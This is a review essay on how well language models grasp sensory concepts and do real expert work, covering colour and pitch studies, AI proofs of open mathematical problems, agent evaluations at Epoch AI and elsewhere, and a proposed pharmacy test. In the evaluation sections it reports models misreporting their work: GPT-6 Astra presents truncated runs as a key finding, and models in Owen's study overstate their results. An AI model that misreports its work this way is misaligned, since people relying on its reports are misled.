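ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

where n is the number of objects and d is the difference between the two ranks of each object. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated orders give about 0. The first column of results averages the correlations of individual participants, while the second compares group averages, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

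| Comparison | Number of colours | Difference between the objects in a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind people with sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 with blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 with sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 |

Blind people were closer to sighted people than GPT-4 was. Their estimates also closely followed other people's ratings of how much colour helped each object serve its purpose (0.82, compared with 0.84 for sighted people), which suggests that they worked out the number of colours from that purpose. Hauptman and colleagues interpret the second column as evidence that blind people and GPT-4 learn from language in partly different ways. But with only 30 pairs, a rough 95% interval around 0.23 runs from −0.14 to 0.54, so that column is weak evidence about how GPT-4 differs from either group.

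GPT-4 did better on the arbitrary facts that blind people often lack. For example, it labelled aardvarks brown and axolotls pink. A quiz on the colours of objects would therefore rank it above blind people whose estimates on the harder task were closer than its own to those of sighted people. It made at least one odd mistake, giving scrapbooking tape far more colours than people did.

GPT-4's explanations would have misled an examiner. It began its answer about the instruction manual with "Most I've seen", although Hauptman and colleagues describe this version as trained only on text. A sighted participant gave much the same reason and had the experience to support it. A blind participant reasoned that a single colour would make the manual easy to find among other booklets.

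### The colour wheel and the octave

Another approach is to ask models to rate how similar two sensations are. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) did this in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, giving three GPT models text descriptions of pairs of colours, tones, tastes and other stimuli. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness, 0.84 for colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute on the same note. The consonant result is stronger than 0.57 suggests, because the ratings from two halves of the human sample correlated with each other at only 0.63.

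When the researchers drew a map that placed similar colours close together, GPT-4's ratings produced the familiar colour wheel. The ratings for pitch produced a spiral. The distance between two tones in semitones is

12 × log₂(f₂/f₁)

so tones of 440 and 880 hertz are 12 semitones, or one octave, apart. People hear notes an octave apart as unusually similar, and the models' ratings also rose at 12 semitones.

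The pitch data were new, so the models could not have memorised them. They might still have matched the frequencies to named notes, so Marjieh and colleagues shifted the frequencies a tenth of a semitone away from any standard note. GPT-4's correlation remained high, at 0.95. But GPT-4 cited octaves in 10 of 13 comparisons where one frequency was twice the other, and someone deaf from birth could learn from a textbook that doubling a frequency raises a note by an octave.

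The models received the colours as hex codes, which state how much red, green and blue light a screen should mix, so a model could estimate similarity by arithmetic. When the researchers replaced the codes with colour names, GPT-4's correlation fell only from 0.84 to 0.79, so it did not depend on that arithmetic. In a separate task, GPT-4 named colours from a list of 15 words, and it did worse when the researchers switched to a less common notation. It also chose "turquoise" as the main name for 46 of 330 colour samples, compared with 15 for people. Even in these favourable cases, a model can estimate how similar colours are and still misplace the boundaries between them.

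### Ratings for the senses and the body

A larger study by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, covered 4,442 words and 18 features. Seven features, such as how pleasant something is or how easy it is to imagine, were not directly about the senses. Six concerned sensation, including touch, taste and awareness of one's own body, and five concerned movement of body parts. The researchers compared ratings by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini with existing ratings from more than 4,000 people.

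The next table gives rank correlations for the two GPT models, most of them from an earlier version of the study, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*

| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Movement of the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Median of the 7 non-sensory features | 0.64 | 0.77 |
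| Median of the 11 sensory and motor features | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Xu and colleagues also checked whether each model resembled individual people as closely as people resembled each other. In 16 of 28 comparisons on non-sensory features, they found no evidence that the model fell short. The same was true of 4 of 24 comparisons on sensory features and 2 of 20 on motor features, and all six of these involved GPT-4.

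Motor features may be harder because people write about them less, or because understanding them depends more on having a body. The ratings cannot separate these explanations. The decline was less even when measured by whether words that are far apart in one person's ratings are also far apart in a model's. For the GPT models, similarity was only slightly lower on sensory features than on non-sensory ones, but much lower on motor features. For the Google models, it was much lower on both sensory and motor features.

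The wording of the task affects what the ratings mean. When asked how strongly they experienced a word through the senses or through movement, the models replied that they had no body, so Xu and colleagues asked how strongly "human beings" experience it. The models were then predicting what people would say, which requires knowledge of people's reports but no experience of smell or movement. The human ratings were also public before the models were trained, so some may have been in the training data. Partly for this reason, *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) tested simpler numerical representations of words instead of large language models.

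### Whether training on images helps

Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for the features that people's ratings linked most closely to sight. The strength of that link accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement across the 18 features, and for 26% when they compared Gemini with PaLM. They treated GPT-4 and Gemini as trained on images and the other two models as trained only on text, and concluded that training on images probably helped.

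The models in each pair also differed in many other ways, and other comparisons give little support to this explanation. In Marjieh and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 outperformed the earlier models by 0.15 for colour and by 0.16 for both pitch and taste, though pictures could hardly have taught it about pitch or taste. Xu and colleagues themselves report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. It is also unclear whether GPT-4 counts as a model trained on images, since Hauptman and colleagues used a version from June 2023 as their example of a model trained only on text.

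*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) made a cleaner comparison, between text models and image-trained models built from them. On a test of sensory differences between words, BERT scored 72% and its image-trained version scored 64%. Qwen-7B scored 61% and Qwen-VL-Chat scored 62%. Adding images therefore does not guarantee better knowledge of sensory words, though these models are small and larger ones might still benefit.

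All these tests described things in words or codes, except one in which Marjieh and colleagues showed GPT-4 the actual colours. A model needs image input to say what colour the car in a photograph is, however well it knows what colours cars usually are.

### Newer models and unprompted answers

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 features, such as colour, touch and emotion. The best correlation with people's ratings was only about 0.1 below the level of agreement among people. Larger models did better.

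The result was very different when the models had to choose what to mention. Chlapanis and colleagues gave them 293 abstract words and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. A person might connect "art" with a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories (senses and movement, inner states, social life, and associations between words) and compared how often each category came up for each word. No model's average correlation with people exceeded 0.38, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97. The models gave too many word associations and mentioned emotions and inner states too rarely. Larger models did no better, and training on images did not close the gap.

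The human participants had answered in German and the models in English, but a second experiment, based on a different study, gave almost the same result (0.37 for the best models and 0.92 for people). A more serious limitation is that the human figures compare averages over many people. One person who listed four properties for each word would also score well below 0.97, so part of the gap comes from comparing a crowd with a single model answering repeatedly.

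Still, the same models came much closer to people when they only had to rate words. They evidently had much of the relevant knowledge but did not use it as people do, rather like the blind participants who knew the colours of fruit but did not sort it by colour. An examiner who asks only for ratings would miss this difference in how the knowledge is used.

A model's sensory ratings can also improve through training on human ratings. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, began with GPT-4o mini, whose ratings for sight correlated at −0.08 with people's, even though the model accepts images. After further training on human ratings, its correlations exceeded 0.8 for 7 of 11 sensory and motor features. Training on Dutch ratings also improved its ratings of English words, so it had learned more than a list of answers.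 But training on sensory knowledge in a question-and-answer format barely improved its ratings. Neither kind of training gave the model new sensory experience, and what it learned depended heavily on the form of the task.

### What the comparison can establish

Blind people can draw on other senses, and they can ask a friend why a banana changes colour as it ripens. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2023) point out in *A blind spot for large language models* that a text-only model does not receive even the sounds of words. The amount of text it is trained on partly makes up for this. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would take 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text.

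When a text-only model succeeds, it shows that the information was available in text, as Marjieh and colleagues argue, but not that a person could extract it in a lifetime. A model that fails may have missed information that a better model might find in the same text. Blind people are better evidence of what conversation can teach, since they hear far less language than a model reads and still learn why colours vary. Their other senses probably help them make sense of what they hear.

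A model whose ratings correlate highly with average ratings can also make serious mistakes about particular things, like the scrapbooking tape, and the correlation gives no direct evidence of how well it would judge objects that nobody has described. Kim and colleagues' island task comes closer to testing that. The original objects have been in print since 2021, so an examiner adapting the task for a model could invent new ones and ask how the answer would change if an object's colour started or stopped serving a purpose.

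## Language models doing the work itself

A model can answer questions about the colours of invented objects well without showing contributory expertise, which requires doing the work of a field and adding to it. In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI could help a researcher who was stuck but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Thirteen months later, he was going through a list of AI proofs that included one for a problem that had been among his favourites since 1998.

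### Proofs of long-open problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, on the recommendation of an advisory group that included Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes one of them, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

The conjecture concerns puzzles in which a solver gives each of many variables one of k values. Every constraint links two variables, and pairs each value of the first with exactly one value of the second. If some assignment satisfies all the constraints, a computer can find it easily, because the value of one variable fixes the values of all the variables connected to it. According to the conjecture, puzzles that are only nearly solvable are much harder. For any small ε and δ, there is a k for which it is NP-hard to tell apart

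puzzles where some assignment satisfies at least 1 − ε of the constraints

and

puzzles where no assignment satisfies more than δ of them.

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, so computer scientists expect no fast method for it. The conjecture matters because it implies limits on approximation. For example, a method from the 1990s divides the members of a network into two groups so that the number of links between the groups is always at least 87.8% of the maximum possible. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

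OpenAI also published a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal argument against fixed rules. Unlike a judge's verdict in an imitation game, Lean's result does not depend on trust in the author or on how impressive the writing is. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the conjecture.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Her first impression, which she texted him that night, was that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI. It named earlier results without explaining why they applied, and many of its citations were irrelevant. Proofs in this area usually represent each value of a variable by a long string of bits, called a code, and then test a few positions in the string while allowing for some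 noise. Moshkovitz found neither of the standard codes in this proof. It used a new one with a recursive construction, which she called "some alien craziness".

Collins could discuss a gravitational-wave detector as a physicist would but had never built one. OpenAI's system was in almost the reverse situation, because it did the work and then explained it badly. A specialist who judged the system by its prose might well have taken it for an outsider who had picked up the vocabulary. But OpenAI's Astra model gave a better explanation when Moshkovitz asked what the paper established about the noise test, putting together an answer from claims scattered throughout the text.

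Other results followed quickly. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s that Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It compares two ways of combining the entries aᵢⱼ of an n × n table of numbers:

determinant = Σ sgn(σ) a₁σ(1) a₂σ(2) … aₙσ(n)

permanent = Σ a₁σ(1) a₂σ(2) … aₙσ(n)

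Both sums run over every way σ of matching rows with columns, and they differ only in the factor sgn(σ), which is +1 or −1. A computer can compute the determinant with a number of additions and multiplications that grows like a fixed power of n. Anthropic proved that the permanent needs at least exp(c (log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c, and OpenAI proved a weaker bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed any fixed power nᵏ, which equals exp(k log n), so no fixed power of n is enough operations to compute the permanent.

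A few days earlier, the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic models to prove the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of functions that govern how prime numbers are distributed. The formal proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*), so nobody will check it by reading it.

Specialists also say that AI has solved problems they cared about. As a graduate student, Henry Yuen spent a couple of years on quantum parallel repetition, which concerns games for two players who share quantum entanglement but cannot communicate. If the players cannot be certain of winning one round of a game, a repetition theorem limits their chance of winning all of n rounds played at once, ideally to one that shrinks exponentially as n grows. In August 2026 an OpenAI model proved such a theorem for all two-player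 quantum games. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) described a complicated mix of feelings about the result and wrote that he felt in his bones the importance of the batch of problems it belonged to.

These proofs are the best available evidence that language models can have contributory expertise. They don't show how reliable the ability is, because a success rate can't be calculated from 372 successes when the companies chose which problems to try and which results to announce. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying the company had tried other major problems without success. But a person who proved even one of these theorems would count as a contributor, however many others they had failed to prove.

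A different reservation is that mathematicians do more than prove results. They also explain and simplify them, and decide what to ask next. The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that almost none of the proofs were apparently understood by any human yet. Moshkovitz still suspected that the conjecture had a proof using a more natural code. People took up this work within weeks on the *unit distance problem*, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number grows barely faster than n. An OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026, using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians then improved on it substantially. The model had added something that others in the field could use, as the definition of contributory expertise requires.

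### What the proofs mean for the explanation from text

Collins and Thorne's argument that models "seem to be getting cleverer only because humans are getting cleverer" may be true of some of the Monty Hall puzzles, but it cannot explain a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. There was no solution to copy, and people did not supply one between September 2025 and October 2026, so the change was in the models.

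Another of OpenAI's results is even harder to explain by the content of the training text. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation on n quantum bits quickly if it could consult a suitable table of ordinary yes-or-no answers. OpenAI's system proved that it could. Most experts had expected the opposite, so a system that repeated the prevailing opinion in the literature would have tried to prove the wrong answer.

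Collins and Thorne can fairly reply that these were old questions. Complexity theorists had discussed the Unique Games Conjecture for 24 years, and their papers gave the models concepts, partial results and warnings about methods that would fail. People were also still making progress: according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of an AI proof. The models relied heavily on this human work, as any mathematician would. But Collins and Thorne accept that models can review a literature as students and librarians do, and deny only that they can do the original thinking that follows. The proof of the conjecture contains a new code, and producing one is original thought by any ordinary standard.

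Their claim that models fail on new *kinds* of questions needs a different test, because famous conjectures are a heavily discussed kind of question. A newly released game comes closer to such a test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe testing models on the strategy game Slay the Spire, which is almost ten years old, and on its sequel, which came out in 2026. Players build a deck of cards as they go and have to plan many moves ahead. At the original's basic level, GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs. At the hardest level, it won 17% of runs in the original and 35% in the sequel, while the best human players win an estimated 85% and 95%.

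The sequel's hardest level is easier than the original's, so the model's higher score there does not show that it did better without written advice. Still, the model won a third of its runs at a game that people had written much less about. A player who knew only the published strategies for the first game would have had to adapt them. But the sequel shares a genre and many ideas with the original, so the result is evidence about moderately new questions and does not refute Collins and Thorne on questions as strange as their apocalypse puzzle.

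In their second, narrower claim, they accept that computers may generate contributory knowledge, but only in fields close to the "hypernormal" ones, such as molecular biology, where researchers agree on method. They write that progress there is "limited by time and resources only, not by the need for creativity", and that researchers do not have to persuade anyone.

Mathematics fits half of this description. Mathematicians agree almost completely on what counts as a correct proof, but they have no agreed procedure for finding one. If they had, settling the Unique Games Conjecture would have taken only time and resources, and many of Moshkovitz's colleagues would not have doubted that it was true. In the proofs, models contributed where people agreed on how to recognise success but not on how to achieve it, two conditions that Collins and Thorne had combined. Much of their original claim still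 holds, since most sciences have nothing like Lean, but the proofs contradict the part that denied models any creativity.

Collins and Thorne place the human sciences at the opposite end. Experts deciding on a lockdown during an epidemic, for instance, have to predict how people will behave and weigh education against health. Collins and Thorne find it hard to see how computers could contribute, because such judgements vary with moral codes and social settings. The mathematical results have little bearing on this, since a proof checker cannot verify a lockdown policy.

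### Reinforcement learning as practice

The proofs make the origin of the ability a more pressing question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists reinforcement learning, training on text and alignment work among the research behind the model.

In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same problem several times and a program marks each attempt. The training then changes the network in proportion to

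rᵢ − r̄

where rᵢ is the mark for attempt i and r̄ is the average mark. Suppose that the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with 1 mark for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt receives +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The network becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did in the two right attempts, and less likely to repeat what it did in the other six.

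This resembles laboratory work, where people building a TEA laser could succeed with an inverted capacitor whether or not they understood inductance. Training can likewise give a model a useful habit that it cannot explain, and nothing obvious in Collins's theory rules out this route to knowledge. He and Thorne even write that machines that learn games with fixed rules can "practice and memorise far beyond the levels of human competence".

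With this formula, the model learns nothing if all eight attempts fail, because every mark equals the average. A builder whose laser did not work could ask a laboratory with a working one. The model gets similar help only if developers provide it, by starting with easier problems or giving credit for partial success.

A more basic difference is that the model practises whatever the checker rewards. A proof checker rewards a valid argument whether or not a reader can follow it. This could explain why the Unique Games paper was correct and nearly unreadable, although OpenAI may have put little effort into the writing. Supervisors and referees correct a young mathematician's errors, but they also complain about valid proofs that are hard to follow, and in the process the student learns which results mathematicians find interesting.

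So reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is the kind of practice that matters for doing those tasks. The model makes repeated attempts, is corrected by results, and gains skills that go beyond the written instructions. But it does not become a member of a community, which is how Collins thinks people learn what is relevant. This matters in practice when the people who will use the result know the task's standards but mostly have not written them down.

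### Research and design tasks at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on tasks of this kind by giving them its own work. Mantell and Stewart describe the first round, in October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

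In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked language models' results against a list of what they would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with an average of 65%. For comparison, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

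As Hong and colleagues point out, models that score 65% may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so the score does not mean that they did two thirds of the job. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. A report with a serious mistake in its main finding needs revision even if its charts are good.

In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Each step looks like research, and the reported result would have sounded professional. But GPT-6 Astra didn't treat so many blank answers as suspicious, as an experienced researcher would have, and there was no checker to reject its conclusion.

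In a graphic design task, Fable 5.1 drew a chart too crowded to communicate clearly, even though it had received many examples of Epoch's style. A designer at Epoch drew a clean and simple one. The model could presumably have recited the standard advice to keep charts simple.

Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a second round in November with newer models. Again, none of the six met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level in analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the index would not have predicted this gap. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own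 output to better work by people, which makes them poor judges of when a task is finished.

The tests slightly exaggerate the models' failure. The models had one attempt, without the colleagues who would correct a new employee's first chart. Epoch's staff set the standard and judged the results, and some of that standard is a house style that competent outsiders would also get wrong. Hong and colleagues had also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers drop tasks as soon as models can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail.

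Those objections do not explain the blank answers. A run that was cut short is weak evidence about a model's ability, and recognizing this does not require knowing Epoch's house style. Overlooking it is a general research mistake, which a model might make even if it could list the common errors in experimental design.

### Experiments and paid projects

Two further studies asked models to do AI research. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents two research questions that people had already investigated but whose results were not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering on both questions, but the original authors rejected both results.

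Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate. The original authors knew the problems best, but they may also have favoured their own approach, and having outside researchers mark the work would have helped with that. The split between engineering and research is still informative, because the agents got far enough with the engineering for the research itself to be the problem. An agent can find out whether a program runs by running it, but it has to judge whether an experiment answers the question, and the agents' judgement was not good enough for the people who had asked.

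Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their reports. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence that they can invent one.

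This result complicates the explanation based on checkability. A training method can in principle be checked easily, by training a model with it and measuring the improvement. But each check takes time and money, so a model can make far fewer attempts than at a short mathematics problem. Because the reports were overstated, anyone who evaluated the research only by reading the write-up would also have thought better of the method than the measurements justified.

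The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI product with the one a paid professional delivered, and count it as a success if a client would accept it as at least as good.

When the index first appeared, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. More recent figures are 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. With 240 projects, going from 2.5% to 15.8% means going from 6 successes to 38. Some of the improvement may come from better software around the models, which the Center for AI Safety introduced at the same time. The scores therefore measure the whole agent, including its tools, and not just the network.

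Fable 5 still failed on about five projects in six, though it could surely have discussed most of them well enough to reassure a client. Freelance work in these fields often means making a drawing, a recording or a video, and a small visible fault can make the whole product useless, while a conversation can still be good despite a small mistake.

### Laboratory advice and laboratory results

The difference between knowing about work and doing it is easier to see in a laboratory. For the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues worked with dozens of virologists to write 322 questions about practical problems that come up in experiments. Many included images. Expert virologists, who could use the internet, averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts.

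Götting and colleagues intended the test to cover tacit knowledge. The questions can only cover what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, because the virologists had just put it into words. No written question can test a skilled worker's manual ability. Scores on such a test can also be a poor measure of the ability to do the work. The experts scored about half as much as the model, although they could run an experiment and it could not.

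*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026 by a different Hong and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Participants attempted a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. About half could use mid-2025 language models, and the others had only the internet. The main measure was whether a participant completed a core group of tasks. Four of 77 people with the models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 without them (6.6%).

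A rough 95% interval for the difference is

5.2% − 6.6% ± 1.96 × √(0.052 × 0.948/77 + 0.066 × 0.934/76) ≈ −1.4% ± 7.5%

or from about −9 to +6 percentage points. The models of that time clearly did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. A small benefit is still possible, because so few people in either group completed the core tasks that the trial could hardly have detected one. On individual tasks, people with the models did slightly better on four out of five, though none of these differences was statistically significant.

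The trial measured whether novices could put the models' advice into practice, so its poor result does not show that the models' answers in the written test were empty talk. A novice may not know what to ask, may describe a problem inaccurately, or may follow good advice clumsily. The model has only the novice's messages and pictures to go on, so it cannot correct a mistake that they don't reveal. An expert virologist who could only exchange messages with the novices would have faced the same difficulties. A third group with such an adviser would have shown how much of the poor result was due to the models and how much to giving advice by text.

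A chatbot answers questions as they arise, as telephone calls did for the TEA laser builders. But those builders were already physicists who knew enough to describe what had gone wrong.

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Newer ones may give clearer instructions or interpret images better, but the person following their advice would still need practised manual skills.

### Diagnosis and robot control

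Doctors also combine knowledge with physical work, but a simulation can leave the physical part out. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study of MAI-DxO, the company's own system, that the company published in *Science*. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases. They started with only some of the facts and had to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order before giving a diagnosis.

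| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

This is much closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam is. A system that knew the textbook description of every disease but could not decide what to ask next would have done badly. The emergency cases are a more useful comparison than the journal cases, because the journal chooses its cases partly for being unusual, a generalist would normally send such patients to a specialist, and some published cases may have been in the system's training text.

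The simulation still did part of the doctor's job. A simulated patient answers a clear question clearly, and a simulated test comes back as a written result. In a clinic, somebody has to examine the abdomen, notice that the patient is frightened, or realise that an answer about alcohol is probably untrue. The study supports the claim that the system can choose tests and reason from their results better than the generalists did, but it didn't test whether the system can examine a patient.

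Language models can now try to control a body directly. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a 95% interval for its success rate would run from about 51% to 71%, but attempts at the same task probably tend to succeed or fail together, which would make the real uncertainty larger.

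Dreyfus and Collins argued for decades about whether intelligence requires a body, and neither expected a program that had learned mostly from text to be given one. The result shows that a language model can turn some of what it knows into movement, but no employer would accept its success rate from a person carrying boxes. Simulated floors and objects behave more predictably than real ones, so the score probably overstates how well the model would do real physical work.

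### Which kinds of work models can do

The next table compares these results. The entries about writing and physical work are rough judgements, and the studies used different models, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Work | How people check the result | How much of the know-how is in writing | Physical part | What the best AI system did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | A program checks each step | Most of it | None | Proved famous open problems |
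| Slay the Spire 2, hardest level | The player wins or loses | Little at first | None | Won 35%, against about 95% for top players |
| Diagnosis in simulated cases | Comparison with the known diagnosis | Most of it | Left out | 80% to 83%, well above generalists |
| Inventing a training method | Expensive experiments | Some | None | 15% of the human method's improvement |
| Research and design at Epoch AI | Staff judge it | Some | None | 82% of requirements, but no task up to standard |
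| Freelance projects | Judges compare it with a professional's work | Varies | None | 15.8% acceptable |
| Laboratory work by novices with AI advice | The experiment works or fails | Some | Large | No significant benefit |
| Control of a humanoid | The robot completes the task or fails | Little | Simulated | 61 of 100 attempts |

Easy, reliable checking seems to help models most. It lets developers train a model on huge numbers of attempts, and it lets the model find its own mistakes while it works. But it is not sufficient, because a game of Slay the Spire has a clear result and the best human players are still far ahead of models at the hardest level.

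A large literature also helps, but it cannot be the whole explanation. People have written a great deal about how to design charts and experiments, yet the models did worse at both than at diagnosis. Written advice on these subjects tends to be general, such as recommendations for simple charts and careful controls, and readers must recognise for themselves when a particular chart is too crowded or a particular result too strange. The literature on diagnosis, by contrast, is full of individual cases that include the answer.

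The evidence on physical work is the thinnest. Novices did the physical work in the laboratory trial, and the robot test used a simulated body, so neither measured how well a model can handle real equipment. The freelance projects and the tasks at Epoch take place entirely on a computer, so they show that physical difficulty is not the only obstacle. On such tasks a model can produce a complete product and describe it confidently, but a client or colleague still has to look closely to find out whether it is any good.

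## How to build a test that separates fluency from competence

Hospital pharmacy is a convenient occupation for working through a test from start to finish. Pharmacists in hospitals read patients' drug charts, look for mistakes and advise doctors on what to change. Much of this work is reading and writing, so a language model can attempt it, but a model can also talk well about it without being able to do it. The proposed test combines methods that researchers have mostly used separately.

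The test should have *construct validity*, meaning its scores are good evidence for the claim people base on them. Many tests of language models do badly on this. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53% of the benchmark papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers intended, 16% reported uncertainty or ran a statistical test, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, because two experts coding the same paper agreed only moderately.

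### Deciding what to claim

Bean and colleagues recommend starting with a precise definition of the ability, including what it leaves out, and measuring its parts separately. "Understands pharmacy" is too vague to test. A better claim is that, given an adult inpatient's written record, the model finds the medication problems that need action and proposes safe changes about as well as a practising hospital pharmacist. This leaves out preparing medicines, examining patients and persuading surgeons, so a good score would not be evidence of those skills.

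Reviewing a patient's medication involves noticing that something is wrong, identifying what it is, and proposing a suitable change. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, scored these steps separately when they ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the records of 277 patients in England. The model raised an alarm for every patient who had a problem, and correctly raised none for 83% of the others. But it got all the problems and changes right for only 46.9% of patients. Errors of context, such as applying a standard guideline without adjusting it to the patient, outnumbered factual errors six to one. Scoring only whether the model noticed a problem would have greatly overstated its competence.

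### Who takes part

Each game puts two players in front of a judge, who types questions and decides which player is the practising hospital pharmacist. One player always is. The other comes from one of four sources:

| Second player | Games | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 270 | To measure how well it talks |
| A person immersed in hospital pharmacy who has never practised | 270 | To show how far conversation alone can take someone |
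| A person who has only read about it | 45 | To check that the judges can expose a pretender |
| Another pharmacist, handled like a pretender | 45 | To check that nothing except the answers gives players away |

The immersed players could be people who have spent many years running a pharmacy department's computer system or sitting on a hospital's medicines committee. The readers could be science graduates who spend forty hours with textbooks and guidelines but do not talk to pharmacists. Arsal and colleagues used mobility specialists only as judges in their street-crossing experiment, and suggested that later studies have such specialists pretend too.

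The players also need comparable conditions. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) takes the idea of a "species-fair" comparison from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't understand gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported, so they may drop toys only because of poor motor control. Firestone recommends giving machines human limits and people machine limits, and adapting the task to each where equal limits are impossible. In the pharmacy test, all the players would therefore work from the same written record, none could telephone the ward, and either all or none could search for information.

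Every player in the pharmacy test should also see the same worked examples. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models at handling deeply nested sentences. The people had received training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When another researcher gave the models a few examples, the models did as well as the people or better.

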